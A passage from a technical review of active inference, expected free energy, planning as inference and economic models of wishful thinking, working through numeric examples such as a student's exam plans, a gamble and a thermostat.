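The first term, information gain, now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises FEF tries to get what it wants while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from FEF gives EFE exactly. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the theory includes curiosity because EFE is defined to include it, and that curiosity doesn't follow from minimising free energy.

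How much FEF discourages learning depends on where the preferences enter the model. If they enter only through outcomes, so that g(o, s) is g(o) q(s | o), the information terms cancel and FEF becomes −E[ln g(o)]. The student would then ignore the clue and divide her time, with an FEF of 0.940 against 0.984. She would be indifferent to learning instead of averse to it.

A related problem is that expected free energy, unlike variational free energy, is not an upper bound on surprise. Variational free energy can't fall below surprise, so an agent that lowers it usually lowers surprise too. Expected free energy normally lies below expected surprise, by the amount of the epistemic value. For the algebra plan, expected free energy is 0.898 and expected surprise is 0.984. A plan with a more informative outcome would lower expected free energy further without making a pass any more likely.

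Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recover expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy by adding priors to the model. Besides a prior for preferred states, they add "epistemic priors", which make a plan more probable if it could lead to many different states, a state more probable if it produces clear observations, and an observation more probable if it would teach the agent how the world works. Minimising variational free energy in the enlarged model then means minimising average expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. They tested the method in three simulated environments. One was a T-shaped maze with a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward, and the added priors were enough to make the agent seek that information.

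This shows that one procedure can handle both perception and planning, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't really answer Millidge and colleagues. Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors in order to derive expected free energy, and the priors are odd as beliefs. Unlike an ordinary prior, which is fixed before the evidence arrives, they change with the agent's current beliefs. An agent with such a prior "expects" to see informative things in much the same sense that it expects to see pleasant ones.

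Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, trace some of the confusion to notation. Papers on active inference use P(o) for both the outcomes an agent prefers and the outcomes its model predicts. Learning changes the agent's predictions but usually not its preferences. Champion and colleagues therefore use separate forecast and target distributions. But they find that a single definition yields all four common versions of expected free energy only if the agent's preferences fit its model of how states produce outcomes. Under the algebra plan, for instance, no state gives the student more than a 0.8 chance of passing, so a target that fits her model can't give passing a probability of 0.9, however much she wants to pass.

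### How the preferences are set and what they do

Simulated agents don't get their preferences from survival. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the designer generally has to specify them in advance, and that this amounts to designing a reward function. The argument from circularity is therefore much weaker outside biology, because active inference also needs someone to specify what the agent wants.

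They compared four ways of doing so. Their agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the opposite corner in four moves, without knowing beforehand what each move did. A "hard" preference put nearly all its probability on one square, and a "soft" one spread some of it to nearby squares. Some agents had a different preference distribution for each time step, which marked out a route, and others had a preference only for the final goal.

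With hard preferences and a marked route, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and a marked route learned more slowly and occasionally failed. Agents with only the final goal did worse, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. But they discovered all six successful routes and learned more about the grid.

The failures arose because agents without a marked route often gave a lower risk to plans they had hardly tried than to plans that worked. Suppose the preference distribution gives 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. An agent that knows a good route is certain it will be on the wrong square after each of its first three moves. Each of those moves adds 4.61 nats to the risk, and the total for the plan is 13.9. If the agent has no idea where a plan leads, it spreads its prediction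 evenly over all nine squares. This adds only 1.91 nats per move and 7.6 in total, so the unknown plan looks closer to the goal.

Such an agent isn't wishful in Kunda's sense, since it has not reasoned its way to a welcome conclusion. But a plan can have low risk because its predictions are vague, as well as because its prospects are good. In the experiment, this sometimes helped, because agents that tried an unfamiliar plan learned where it led. The agents also chose each move by adding up support from many plans, which protected them from some bad plans.

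Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that standard active inference has linear regret. Regret is the total reward an agent misses over many episodes, compared with an agent that knows the environment and acts optimally. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing a similar amount of reward per episode however much experience it has.

One reason is that the standard agent chooses actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. The student would choose algebra with probability 0.51 and divide her time with probability 0.49. As long as the strength of the preferences stays the same, each worse action keeps some minimum probability, so the agent never stops making mistakes.

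Always taking the best-scoring action doesn't solve the problem, because information gain shrinks too quickly. Suppose the best revision method happens to give poor results the first few times the student uses it. She should keep trying it while her estimate might be too low. But the likely error in her estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, whereas the information gained from another trial shrinks with the number of trials itself. After 100 trials, the error is about a tenth of its original size and the information gain about a hundredth. The information gain becomes too small to make her try the method again while her estimate could still be wrong, and in some environments there is a fixed chance that she abandons the best method for good. Giving information gain a larger constant weight delays this but doesn't prevent it.

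Information about the current state causes a further loss, even for an agent that already knows all the probabilities and rewards. The student's clue works the same way. If she took a new exam every month, each with a different unknown weak topic, she would pass two fewer in every hundred for as long as she continued.

To fix this, Kandemir and Çelikok drop the state information and take the square root of the information gain about how the world works, scaled by how much is at stake. When the agent's description of the states is exact, regret then grows only with the square root of time, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. With a fixed reward, this guarantee is still weaker than that of a method that explores according to its uncertainty about value. The adjusted version has the advantage when goals change in response to the agent's experience, because information about the world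 is useful whatever the goal turns out to be. These results concern efficient learning, and an animal could still follow the unadjusted rule and learn less efficiently. But they count against the idea that expected free energy is the best way to balance goals and curiosity.

### Whether all thinking is wishful

Kruglanski, Jasko and Friston (2020), in *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking*, apply active inference to motivated belief. They ask why people sometimes seek information and readily change their minds, and at other times avoid information or resist changing their minds. Drawing on active inference and on psychological research into "epistemic motivation", the motives people have for acquiring knowledge, they argue that forming any belief requires motivation. They therefore reject the usual explanations, which set cognition against motivation.

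This is plausible as a claim about inquiry. Someone has to care about a question before looking into it, and Kunda counted the wish to be accurate as a motive. But wanting to know which topic is weak differs from wanting it to be algebra. Epistemic value rewards the student for finding out, whatever the answer. If "wishful" also covers her curiosity, then all thinking is wishful, and the word no longer distinguishes what Kunda's coffee drinkers did.

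Active inference can predict that someone will avoid information. Suppose a patient can take a perfectly reliable test for an illness, and her preference distribution gives 0.60 to a clear result, 0.39 to no result and 0.01 to a bad result. If she thinks she has a 0.2 chance of being ill, taking the test has an expected free energy of 0.83 and not taking it has 0.94, so she takes it. If she thinks the chance is 0.5, taking the test has an expected free energy of 1.87 and not taking it still has 0.94, so she avoids it. She would learn more from the test in the second case, but she avoids it because a bad result is itself an outcome she wants to avoid.

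Her belief, however, stays at 0.5. Choosing which evidence to look at doesn't bias an agent that reads the evidence honestly. Before the student takes her mock exam, she expects a good mark with probability 0.52 and a poor mark with probability 0.48. A good mark would raise her belief that she is well prepared to 0.46, and a poor mark would lower it to 0.125. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.3, which is where she started. No choice of test can make her expect to become more confident. Her confidence would rise on average only if she discounted the poor mark, or forgot that she had looked only where good news was likely.

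Tschantz and colleagues say that active inference agents look for information mainly in places that also serve their preferences. Kunda's subjects searched their memories in a similarly one-sided way, but a one-sided search biases belief only when the searcher fails to notice that it is one-sided. Expected free energy could explain the search, but an agent that updates by Bayes' rule from a prior unaffected by its preferences would not fail in this way. Kruglanski and colleagues' argument therefore better explains when people inquire than why they end up believing what they want. To explain biased beliefs as well, the theory has to put preferences into the priors that the agent uses to interpret evidence.

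### The dark room, and the line between belief and desire

The best-known objection to active inference is the dark room problem. If agents want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since they could predict everything that happened in it. People and animals don't do this.

Defenders answer that an animal has optimistic priors. It expects to be fed and warm, so hunger in the dark room is surprising, and the animal can remove the surprise only by leaving to find food. Junker and colleagues describe a similar 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues. The agent first saw a successful sequence of movements that it could not affect, and learned to expect that sequence. Once it could act, it made its observations match this expectation.

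For this to work, the priors must resist contrary evidence. If the hungry animal treated its hunger as evidence, it would learn to expect an empty stomach and stay where it was. But the philosopher Colin Klein objects that animals also need to learn new values. Someone who discovers that the water is contaminated should stop expecting to drink it when thirsty. The expectation must therefore persist through long periods of thirst but change at once on news of contamination, and an agent would need an enormous list of conditions specifying which evidence should change it. An agent with a separate desire could simply stop wanting to drink the water, without changing its beliefs about it.

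*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues more broadly that theories of this kind leave important parts of cognition and behaviour unexplained. As Junker and colleagues read the paper, the problem is that these theories don't distinguish belief-like states from desire-like ones. An agent should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but it should try to change the world when a desire doesn't match. The philosopher Andy Clark replies that a desire can be a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted, held with enough confidence to cause the action.

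Junker and colleagues think that the later version of the theory has already given up trying to replace desires with beliefs. Programs that use expected free energy store beliefs about how the world works in two sets of numbers, called A and B, and preferred outcomes in a third, called C. The agent updates A and B from experience but usually leaves C unchanged. An agent that prefers seeing red but lives in an entirely blue world would learn to predict blue everywhere and still prefer red. C guides its choices and doesn't change with the evidence about colours, so it functions as a desire, even if the papers call it a belief.

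This reply is convincing, but it takes away much of what made active inference distinctive. If C is a desire, the theory can explain why the animal leaves the dark room, and its agents can want things without expecting them. But it no longer replaces value with belief or predicts wishful thinking. If C is a real expectation, the theory still does both, but Klein's problem returns. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) shows how easily writers switch between the two meanings, since it defines goals as the outcomes "we realistically expect (hope)" to reach. These differ for the student, who hopes for a pass with a weight of 0.9 but realistically expects one with probability 0.3.

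Millidge and colleagues made a similar point from an engineering perspective. They doubted that an agent with only a biased model could predict accurately, and noted that even standard expected free energy seems to need two models. They suggested that the agent instead make a temporary biased copy of its accurate model when it has to plan.

### Whether a thermostat expects its set point

A simpler version of the dispute appeared in the comments on the online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* One commenter, a control systems designer, argued that motivated reasoning comes naturally to any mind that acts on the world. A good temperature controller estimates the temperature. If it predicted that the next reading would be below the set point (the temperature it is meant to maintain), it would add heat until its prediction reached the set point. So unless its heater is already at full power, it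 always predicts the set point. In the same way, the commenter said, a person can't try to win without expecting to win, which is why coaches tell players to believe in themselves.

Another commenter objected that a controller which chooses by prediction must predict the result of each possible action. If it predicted the set point for every action, it couldn't tell a good action from a bad one. The commenter added that a controller could instead work without predictions, by following a fixed rule such as turning the heater on below one temperature and off above another. The control engineer replied that most controllers make only unconditional predictions, and that it is useful to describe even a simple thermostat as predicting that heat will help.

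The two claims are compatible because they concern predictions at different stages. Suppose a room is at 17°C, the set point is 20°C and each level of heating adds one degree. Before choosing, the controller predicts 17, 18, 19 and 20°C for levels zero to three. It picks level three, and from then on it expects 20°C. Its expectation matches its goal because it chose the level that it predicted would reach the goal. With an optimistic prior, the controller would instead expect 20°C before choosing a level.

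A weak heater separates them further. If the heater stops at level two, an accurate controller chooses level two and expects 19 degrees. It can do its best to reach a goal without expecting to succeed, as Salamon reported doing in games she thought she would lose. The engineer granted that a controller could be redesigned to follow the best achievable path, but argued that it would then have replaced its original goal. This argument makes it true by definition that trying involves expecting success. But a student who chooses the plan with a 0.62 chance of passing is, in the ordinary sense, trying to pass.

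A controller that doesn't know its heater's limit will keep wrongly predicting 20 degrees. This looked like motivated reasoning to the engineer. The other commenter called it ignorance or tunnel vision, because motivated reasoning means setting aside knowledge that one would use under less pressure. The engineer answered that failing to learn something unwelcome also counts, and suggested pointing out the error to see whether the person accepts the correction or gets annoyed. A thermostat can't fail that test because it has nowhere to store the correction. The harder case is a mind that knows its heater is weak and still predicts 20 degrees.

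## How planning by inference can distort belief

A mind could know the odds against it and still predict success if it chose its actions by assuming that they would succeed. Engineers build planners that work roughly this way, using a method called planning as inference. The planner assumes that the agent reaches its goal and then infers which actions probably led there. In his tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) explains that planners can then use the many algorithms statisticians already have for inferring causes from observations, and he describes how the method goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance.

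### Conditioning on success

Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O to the agent's model. He calls it "optimality", and here it can stand for reaching the goal. Better outcomes make it more probable:

P(O = 1 | x) = exp(u(x)).

A probability can't exceed one, so every utility has to be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest utility from all of them ensures this without changing the result. The planner then assumes that O = 1 and applies Bayes' rule:

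P(a, x | O = 1) ∝ p(a) p(x | a) exp(u(x)).

Here p(a) is the probability of action a before the agent considers its goal, and p(x | a) is the real chance of outcome x after that action. If each action has only one outcome, the method works well, because actions with better outcomes get exponentially more probability.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option with utility 1 or a gamble that has utility 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is 0.1, so the safe option is ten times better. The agent initially gives the two actions equal probability.

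| What happens | Prior probability | exp(utility) | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.012 |
| Gamble and win | 0.005 | 22,026 | 110.13 | 0.983 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.495 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The agent picks the gamble with probability 0.99. If it gambles, it now believes it has a 99.6% chance of winning (0.983 out of 0.988), although the real chance is still 1%.

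The 99.6% is the correct probability that someone won, given that they gambled and things went well. But the agent needs to know how likely it is to win if it gambles, and using 99.6% as that probability is an error called optimistic inference.

A bad belief doesn't always produce a bad choice. The student passes with probability 0.60 if she studies only algebra and 0.62 if she divides her time. If she assumes that she passes and infers her plan, she gives the two plans probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, which is the right order. The same calculation gives her a 100% chance of passing under either plan, but this does no harm unless she also uses it as a forecast. Because her goal is all-or-nothing, each plan's weight is its real chance of success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conditioning, on a definite success at the end, from Levine's, which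 weights whole trajectories by an exponential of their reward. In the gamble, the agent chooses badly because the exponential makes a win count 22,026 times as much as a loss.

### The price of good luck

The distorted chances, q(x | a), are always the real chances, p(x | a), tilted with λ = 1. The student was choosing what to believe about her exam, but the gambler arrives at the same kind of belief as a by-product of choosing what to do.

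The penalty for distortion comes along too. The result of the conditioning is the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(a, x) u(x) − KL(q(a) ‖ p(a)) − Σ q(a) KL(q(x | a) ‖ p(x | a)).

The middle term is the penalty for departing from the agent's usual choice of actions, and the last term is the penalty for departing from the real chances. In Levine's interpretation, the agent assumes that it can control the world as well as its own actions, but incurs a penalty for every change it makes to the world. Raising the gambler's chance of winning from 0.01 to 0.996 incurs a penalty of 4.56 nats and raises the gambler's expected utility from 0.10 to 9.96. The net value is 5.40, so the gamble looks much better than the safe option, which has a value of 1.

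Assuming that a rare disaster won't happen carries a much smaller penalty than assuming that a miracle will. Suppose that driving fast is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and ends in a crash worth −100 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is −0.01, slightly worse than the 0 from driving slowly. An agent that can change the odds in its plan, subject to a divergence penalty, raises the chance of a safe arrival from 0.99 to practically 1. The penalty is only 0.01 nats, and after subtracting it, driving fast looks worth 0.99. A crash worth −1,000 would leave that figure unchanged. Levine points out that an agent with even a little influence over chance would remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes. If people made the same error, they should ignore small risks much more readily than they believe in miracles.

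The error also builds up over a sequence of decisions. A planner usually values an action by adding its immediate reward to the average value of the states it may lead to. Under unrestricted conditioning, Levine shows, the value becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V is its value. One excellent next state can dominate this kind of average even if the others are terrible and much more likely. The planner repeats the calculation at every step, working backwards from the end, so an unlikely stroke of luck late in the plan can make its first move look attractive.

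### Fixing the chances

Levine's repair is to forbid the agent to change the chances. The planner sets q(x | a) equal to p(x | a) and adjusts only the probabilities of actions. The best choice is then

q(a) ∝ p(a) exp(Σ p(x | a) u(x)).

The gamble has a weight of exp(0.1), or 1.11, and the safe option has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The agent now picks the gamble with probability 0.29 and still gives it a 1% chance of winning.

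That is a high probability for an option with a tenth of the value, but the agent no longer has any false belief. It gambles because the method rewards varied actions, and this reward matters less when utilities are large compared with λ. At λ = 0.25, the repaired agent would gamble only 3% of the time. The unrepaired agent would become even surer of winning, because the penalty for overestimating its chances would be smaller.

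Levine called it "a bit unsatisfying" to fix the chances by hand, since this departs from ordinary inference. He then showed that doing so is a case of structured variational inference, in which a statistician approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Here, every member of that family keeps the real chances. For the gamble, the closest member is 4.07 nats from the exact answer. This is a poor approximation, but the agent plans better with it than with the exact answer because it keeps the real chances. Bayes' rule treats actions and chance events alike, so someone has to specify which of them the agent can choose.

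### Later corrections

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues point out in *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) that researchers use the name "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some add up all possible trajectories, as in the table above. Others look for the single most probable trajectory, which in this example is to gamble and win, so such a planner would be certain that it would win. Others look for the best fixed sequence of actions, which can't adapt to events. The last two methods give an optimal plan when outcomes don't depend on chance, but not in general.

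They propose a separate "planning inference", which removes the reward for variety in actions, so the agent commits to the best policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation). They also include a risk parameter, which is 1/λ in this report's notation. The two changes have different effects, as the gamble shows.

| Method | λ | Chance of choosing the gamble | Predicted chance of winning it |
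|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted conditioning | 1 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Unrestricted conditioning | 10 | 0.48 | 0.027 |
| Levine's repair | 1 | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| Levine's repair | 10 | 0.48 | 0.010 |
| Planning inference | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Planning inference | 10 | 0 | 0.027 |

At λ = 1, planning inference makes the choice slightly worse, because the agent now takes the gamble every time. A high λ heavily penalises assuming good luck, which brings the belief close to the truth, but under the other two methods it also makes the agent choose almost at random. Under planning inference, the agent instead switches to the safe option once λ passes about 2.6, and as λ grows without limit, it maximises expected utility with undistorted beliefs.

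Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the approach on 5,000 small artificial problems in which they controlled the amount of randomness. An approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than the other kinds of inference when randomness was high, but exact versions of the older methods did better when it was low. This fits their argument that the type of inference matters most when randomness is high.

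Active inference researchers have since adopted the correction. In their work on epistemic priors, Nuijten and colleagues compared planners with and without it. In a grid world where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the correction raised the success rate from 4% to 89%. In a maze with random transitions, it lowered the average reward from 0.33 to 0.18. The researchers attribute the grid world failures to poor coordination of the steps, so it's unclear from these experiments how much of the difference came from optimism.

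In a follow-up, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) conclude that curiosity and sound planning need separate corrections. The terms that make an agent seek information don't stop it from relying on favourable events that its policy can't bring about. In three grid worlds, a planner with both corrections outperformed versions that lacked one. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also includes the planning correction in one of the objectives it compares, as a remedy for optimistic inference. Both papers present this correction as a way to account for chance events that the agent can't control. The table suggests that it does so only if relying on luck is also heavily penalised or the planner holds the probabilities of those events fixed.

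The fault can return when an agent is still learning what the chances are. Kandemir and Çelikok note this when deriving a planner of Levine's type. Their planner predicts events using its average estimate of each chance. Without this restriction, a looser factorisation that treats beliefs about how the world works as independent of beliefs about the path ahead would tilt the predictions towards valuable states. The tilt would also start from a geometric mean of the possible chances instead of the ordinary average. For example, if the agent thinks the gamble's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the ordinary average is 0.01 and the geometric mean is about 0.004. The agent therefore starts out more cautious, but after the tilt it still believes it will win with probability 0.99.

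### Whether people make the same mistake

The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone still playing the computer game Civilization at 10 pm, who knows it is time for bed but thinks another half hour won't do much harm. A commenter suggested that this is optimistic inference, in which the brain plans by something like inference but doesn't reliably label what it controls. It should change only the probability of staying up, but it treats the probability of being tired after a late night as something it can influence too. The commenter offered this as a loose hypothesis, without evidence.

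Suppose that playing on has a utility of 1, a tired day has a utility of −3, and the player has a 0.9 chance of being tired after a late night and no chance otherwise. Staying up has an expected utility of −1.7, compared with 0 for going to bed. A planner that holds the chances fixed stays up with probability 0.15. A planner that wrongly treats tiredness as controllable stays up with probability 0.28, and its estimate of the chance of being tired after a late night falls from 0.90 to 0.31.

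The commenter also suggested how the mislabelling might begin. If one part of the brain predicts that the game will continue and another requires that the person not be tired tomorrow, the easiest way to reconcile them is to conclude that a late night needn't cause tiredness. Another commenter argued that the mistake is natural for a system that uses a single model to connect its perceptions, its actions and their results. The connections used to reason from a desired result back to an action, which is control, can also be used to reason from that result back to a perception, which is wishful thinking. An engineer can label the variables in a planner, but a brain would have to learn the labels, and many of them are unclear. Tiredness, for instance, depends partly on things a person controls, such as coffee.

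The conjecture would also fill a gap in the theory of tilted beliefs, which doesn't explain why λ is high for some beliefs and low for others. If the conjecture is right, λ is low for things the brain labels as controllable and very high for things it labels as fixed. In the gamble, the believed chance of winning is 99.6% when λ is 1, 60% when λ is 2, and 7% when λ is 5.

This leads to testable predictions. Beliefs should be most distorted where control is unclear, so a competitor should overestimate the chance of winning more than a spectator who wants the same result just as much. The distortion should grow with the stakes. It should also apply mainly to the person's own plans, so the player should judge correctly how tired a friend will be after the same late night.

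Research on the illusion of control offers some indirect support. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted much more money for it than people who had been handed one. Picking a ticket doesn't change its chance of winning, but it is an action, and a careless planner might label the draw as part of what it controls. However, a high selling price may not reflect a higher estimate of the chance of winning, because people may simply dread giving away a winning ticket they had chosen. The conjecture also requires the false belief to depend on how much the person wants the outcome, which a mistaken sense of control alone wouldn't establish. A better test would vary control and stakes separately and ask people for probabilities.

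Some of the older evidence is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. The children in Marks's card experiment showed a bias although they had no influence over which card they drew. A defender could reply that drawing a card feels like influencing it, but unless someone measures that feeling independently, the reply would fit any result. The same problem arises with gamblers who overrate their next lottery ticket, an example another commenter raised against the essay's own theory.

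The conjecture explains beliefs about the past less well. In the essay's other example, people insist that they did nothing wrong, even when an apology would clearly serve them better. They cannot change what they did, so it is hard to see why a brain would label it as controllable. Kunda's coffee drinkers are easier to explain, because "coffee causes this disease", like "staying up makes me tired", links something the person does to an unwelcome result.

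This account also doesn't explain why people look for reasons, as Kunda's subjects did, since a mislabelled variable would change the probability directly. The Civilization player also thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, which is an excuse rather than a forecast about tomorrow. Nor can the account explain why someone lies awake convinced that a harmless symptom is serious, since the distortion it predicts always favours what a person wants.

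Experience should also correct the labels. The player has presumably been tired after many late nights, and each one was evidence that wanting to feel fresh doesn't help. People learn early that they can't change the weather by wishing, so the conjecture has to explain why they don't learn the same about sleep.

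## Beliefs chosen at a cost

Several economists and psychologists have modelled a wishful belief as something worth having, rather than as the accidental result of a brain mislabelling what it controls. A pleasant expectation makes life better while the outcome is still unknown, and a person may accept some loss in exchange for it. The tilted belief is the simplest result of such a trade. The models differ over what the loss is, which affects how far the belief moves and which risks the believer takes.

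### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, let the loss come from bad decisions. Their agent enjoys looking forward to good outcomes, which gives it a reason to be optimistic, but it also acts on its beliefs, and mistaken beliefs lead to worse choices. Leaving out a discount factor, Brunnermeier and Parker score a belief by

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u],

where Ê is an average under the belief the agent adopts and E is an average under the true probabilities. The first half is the pleasure of anticipation. The second is what the agent really gets, given the choices that its belief leads it to make. The agent picks its beliefs once, before it does anything else, and from then on it updates them by Bayes' rule and acts as if they were true.

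Suppose the evidence indicates that the student's exam mark will average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and each mark is worth 0.05 units of utility to her. Suppose also that raising her expected mark by s adds 0.05s to her utility through anticipation, but reduces it by s²/200 because she plans around the wrong mark. Expecting one extra mark then adds 0.05 and takes away 0.005, while expecting ten extra marks adds 0.5 and takes away 0.5. Her best belief is an average of 55. A little optimism always raises her utility in this model, because the gain is proportional to s and the loss is proportional to s², which makes the loss smaller than the gain when s is small.

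In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2013) derives the general formula for a case like this. If anticipation and reality have equal weight, the best shift is κσ²/α, where κ is the utility of each mark, σ² is the variance and α is the scale of the loss from error. If α is five times as large, the student adds only one mark.

Brunnermeier and Parker predict that investors will overestimate their returns and will like skewed bets, which offer a small chance of a very large gain. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, objects that in models of this kind an agent becomes completely deluded when its beliefs have no bearing on its choices, and perfectly realistic when enough is at stake. The agent also never holds a belief that makes it worse off on balance, so these models can't describe people whose optimism ruins them.

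### Beliefs that follow the stakes

Mayraz's own proposal is that judgments of whether something is desirable affect judgments of whether it is likely, without people choosing their beliefs. His formula is the tilted belief, with a "coefficient of relative optimism" ψ (psi) in place of 1/λ, but he derives it without a penalty. He assumes that wanting can't make an impossible event seem possible or a possible one seem impossible. He also assumes that adding the same amount to every utility changes no belief, that a small change in utility changes beliefs only slightly, and that changing the utility of one outcome doesn't change the relative odds of the others. If there are at least three possible events, only the exponential form satisfies these assumptions. *Twisting the truth* (Kovach, 2020) derives a similar rule from assumptions about choices.

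The formula has no term for the harm caused by being wrong, so when ψ equals 1, the student adds five marks however much an error would hurt her.

Beliefs in this model depend on what people have at stake before they choose, so optimists have no general liking for risk. Suppose an investor with ψ = 0.5 considers a share that is equally likely to gain or lose her one unit of utility. She owns none, so she judges the odds correctly and is indifferent to buying. Once she owns it, she believes it will rise with probability 0.73, so buying more seems worthwhile. If she doubles her stake, she raises that probability to 0.88. The model therefore predicts that people will increase risks they have already taken.

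Mayraz also applies it to crime. Suppose a practising criminal with the same ψ has a 0.2 chance of being caught and faces a punishment of 2 units. He believes the chance is 0.08, so his expected punishment is 0.17 units. If the courts double the punishment, he has more reason to hope that he escapes, so his belief falls to 0.03 and his expected punishment falls to 0.13. If the police instead double the true chance of catching him, his expected punishment rises to 0.39.

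### Paying to leave the evidence

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, restore the choice of belief and charge the agent a KL penalty for leaving the evidence. The resulting belief is again the tilted belief, but this agent acts differently from Mayraz's. It chooses its action and its belief together, knowing that each action will come with its own flattering belief. Putting the tilted belief back into the objective gives the value of an action:

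λ ln Σ p(x) exp(u(x)/λ).

This exceeds expected utility whenever the outcome is uncertain, because only then can a person adopt a pleasant belief about it. The investor who was indifferent to her first share would now value it at 0.24 (λ = 2 corresponds to ψ = 0.5), so she would buy it before having any stake in it.

A liking for uncertainty can lead to procrastination. In an example from Caplin and Leahy, doing a task today lowers a person's utility by 1. Doing it tomorrow lowers his utility by 0.5 if he is free and by 2 if he is busy, and the two are equally likely. The average loss from waiting is therefore 1.25, so an unbiased person would do the task today. At λ = 1, the wishful thinker believes he has an 82% chance of being free, which reduces the expected loss from waiting to 0.77. The penalty for this belief adds 0.22, for a total of 0.99, which is slightly less than the loss of 1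 from doing the task today, so he prefers to wait.

In a second version of the model, the agent distorts each new piece of evidence and then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the distorted version. The agent is penalised for misjudging how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. Two people who want opposite things can then read the same uninformative report and both become more confident. This can't happen in the first version, where news that makes an outcome more likely raises everyone's belief in it. But in the second version, beliefs can drift ever further from reality. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people may interpret news in this way from day to day and occasionally recalibrate against all their evidence.

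### Other measures of distance

Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, replace KL divergence with a wider family of penalties,

λ Σ p(x) φ(q(x)/p(x)),

where φ (phi) is a convex function that equals zero when belief and evidence agree. KL divergence belongs to this family. So does a version of the chi-squared statistic, with φ(t) = (t − 1)², which gives

q(x) = p(x) [1 + (u(x) − ū)/(2λ)],

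where ū is the expected utility according to the evidence. At λ = 1, the student's belief that she will pass rises from 0.3 to 0.41, compared with 0.54 under KL divergence.

With this penalty, the value of an action is its average utility plus its variance divided by 4λ. In one of Burgh and Melo's examples, at λ = 1, an agent is indifferent between a sure payoff of 3 and a bet on a fair coin toss that pays 4 or 0. If the agent bets, it becomes certain that the coin will land on the side it chose. But it would prefer a sure 3.1 to either bet, so Burgh and Melo's conclusion that a wishful thinker takes the riskiest option is too strong.

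The choice of φ also determines whether people can rule out a possible outcome or believe in an impossible one. Under KL divergence, a possible outcome always keeps some probability. Under the chi-squared penalty, the student rules out failure once λ falls to 0.15. The family also includes KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, KL(p ‖ q), which allows belief in the impossible. Suppose the evidence rules out an outcome worth 4 units more than the alternative. At λ = 1, the agent maximises 4q + ln(1 − q) by giving that outcome a probability of q = 0.75. Kunda's limit, that people believe what they want only as far as reason permits, therefore depends on the direction of the divergence.

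*Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025) uses a penalty with a threshold. The agent can raise the probability of any outcome without penalty up to a fixed multiple of what the evidence supports, but no further. It raises the probabilities of the best outcomes to this limit and sets those of the worst to zero. If the multiple is five, it values each option by the average of its best fifth of outcomes. Suppose one bet pays 10 with probability 0.1 and another pays 2 with probability 0.5. Both are worth 1 on average, but the agent values the first at 5 and the second at 2. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the agent favours skewed bets, although here it incurs no penalty for its mistakes.

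Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, also use the KL penalty to study when information changes behaviour. They find that it is easier to persuade wishful people to take risks with a high possible payoff than to be careful. Suppose a vaccine costs 0.2 units of utility and gives complete protection against an illness that costs 1. An unbiased person accepts it once the risk of illness passes 0.20. A wishful person refuses it until the risk reaches 0.29 at λ = 1, or 0.38 at λ = 0.5. If one action has the highest possible payoff and another has the widest spread of payoffs, the size of the penalty determines which the person favours.

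### The cost of changing one's mind

In the models with a penalty so far, the agent pays for leaving the evidence. Hyland and Albarracin make it pay for leaving its old belief, even when the evidence says that it should. They argue that resistance to evidence can be a sensible response to real costs, such as mental effort or the loss of friends. With p(s) as the belief before the evidence arrives, their agent chooses q to maximise

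U[q, o] + α E[ln p(o | s)] − λ KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)),

where E is an average over q. U is the "affective utility", or how good it feels to hold belief q after observing o. The second term is accuracy, or how well the belief explains the observation, and α sets its weight. The third is the penalty for moving, with weight λ. If U is constant and both weights are 1, the objective is variational free energy with its sign reversed, and the agent follows Bayes' rule.

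In the simulations, U rises in proportion to the probability of the state the agent hopes for. If u(s) is the utility of being sure of state s, the same steps that gave the tilted belief give

q(s) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)^(α/λ) · exp(u(s)/λ).

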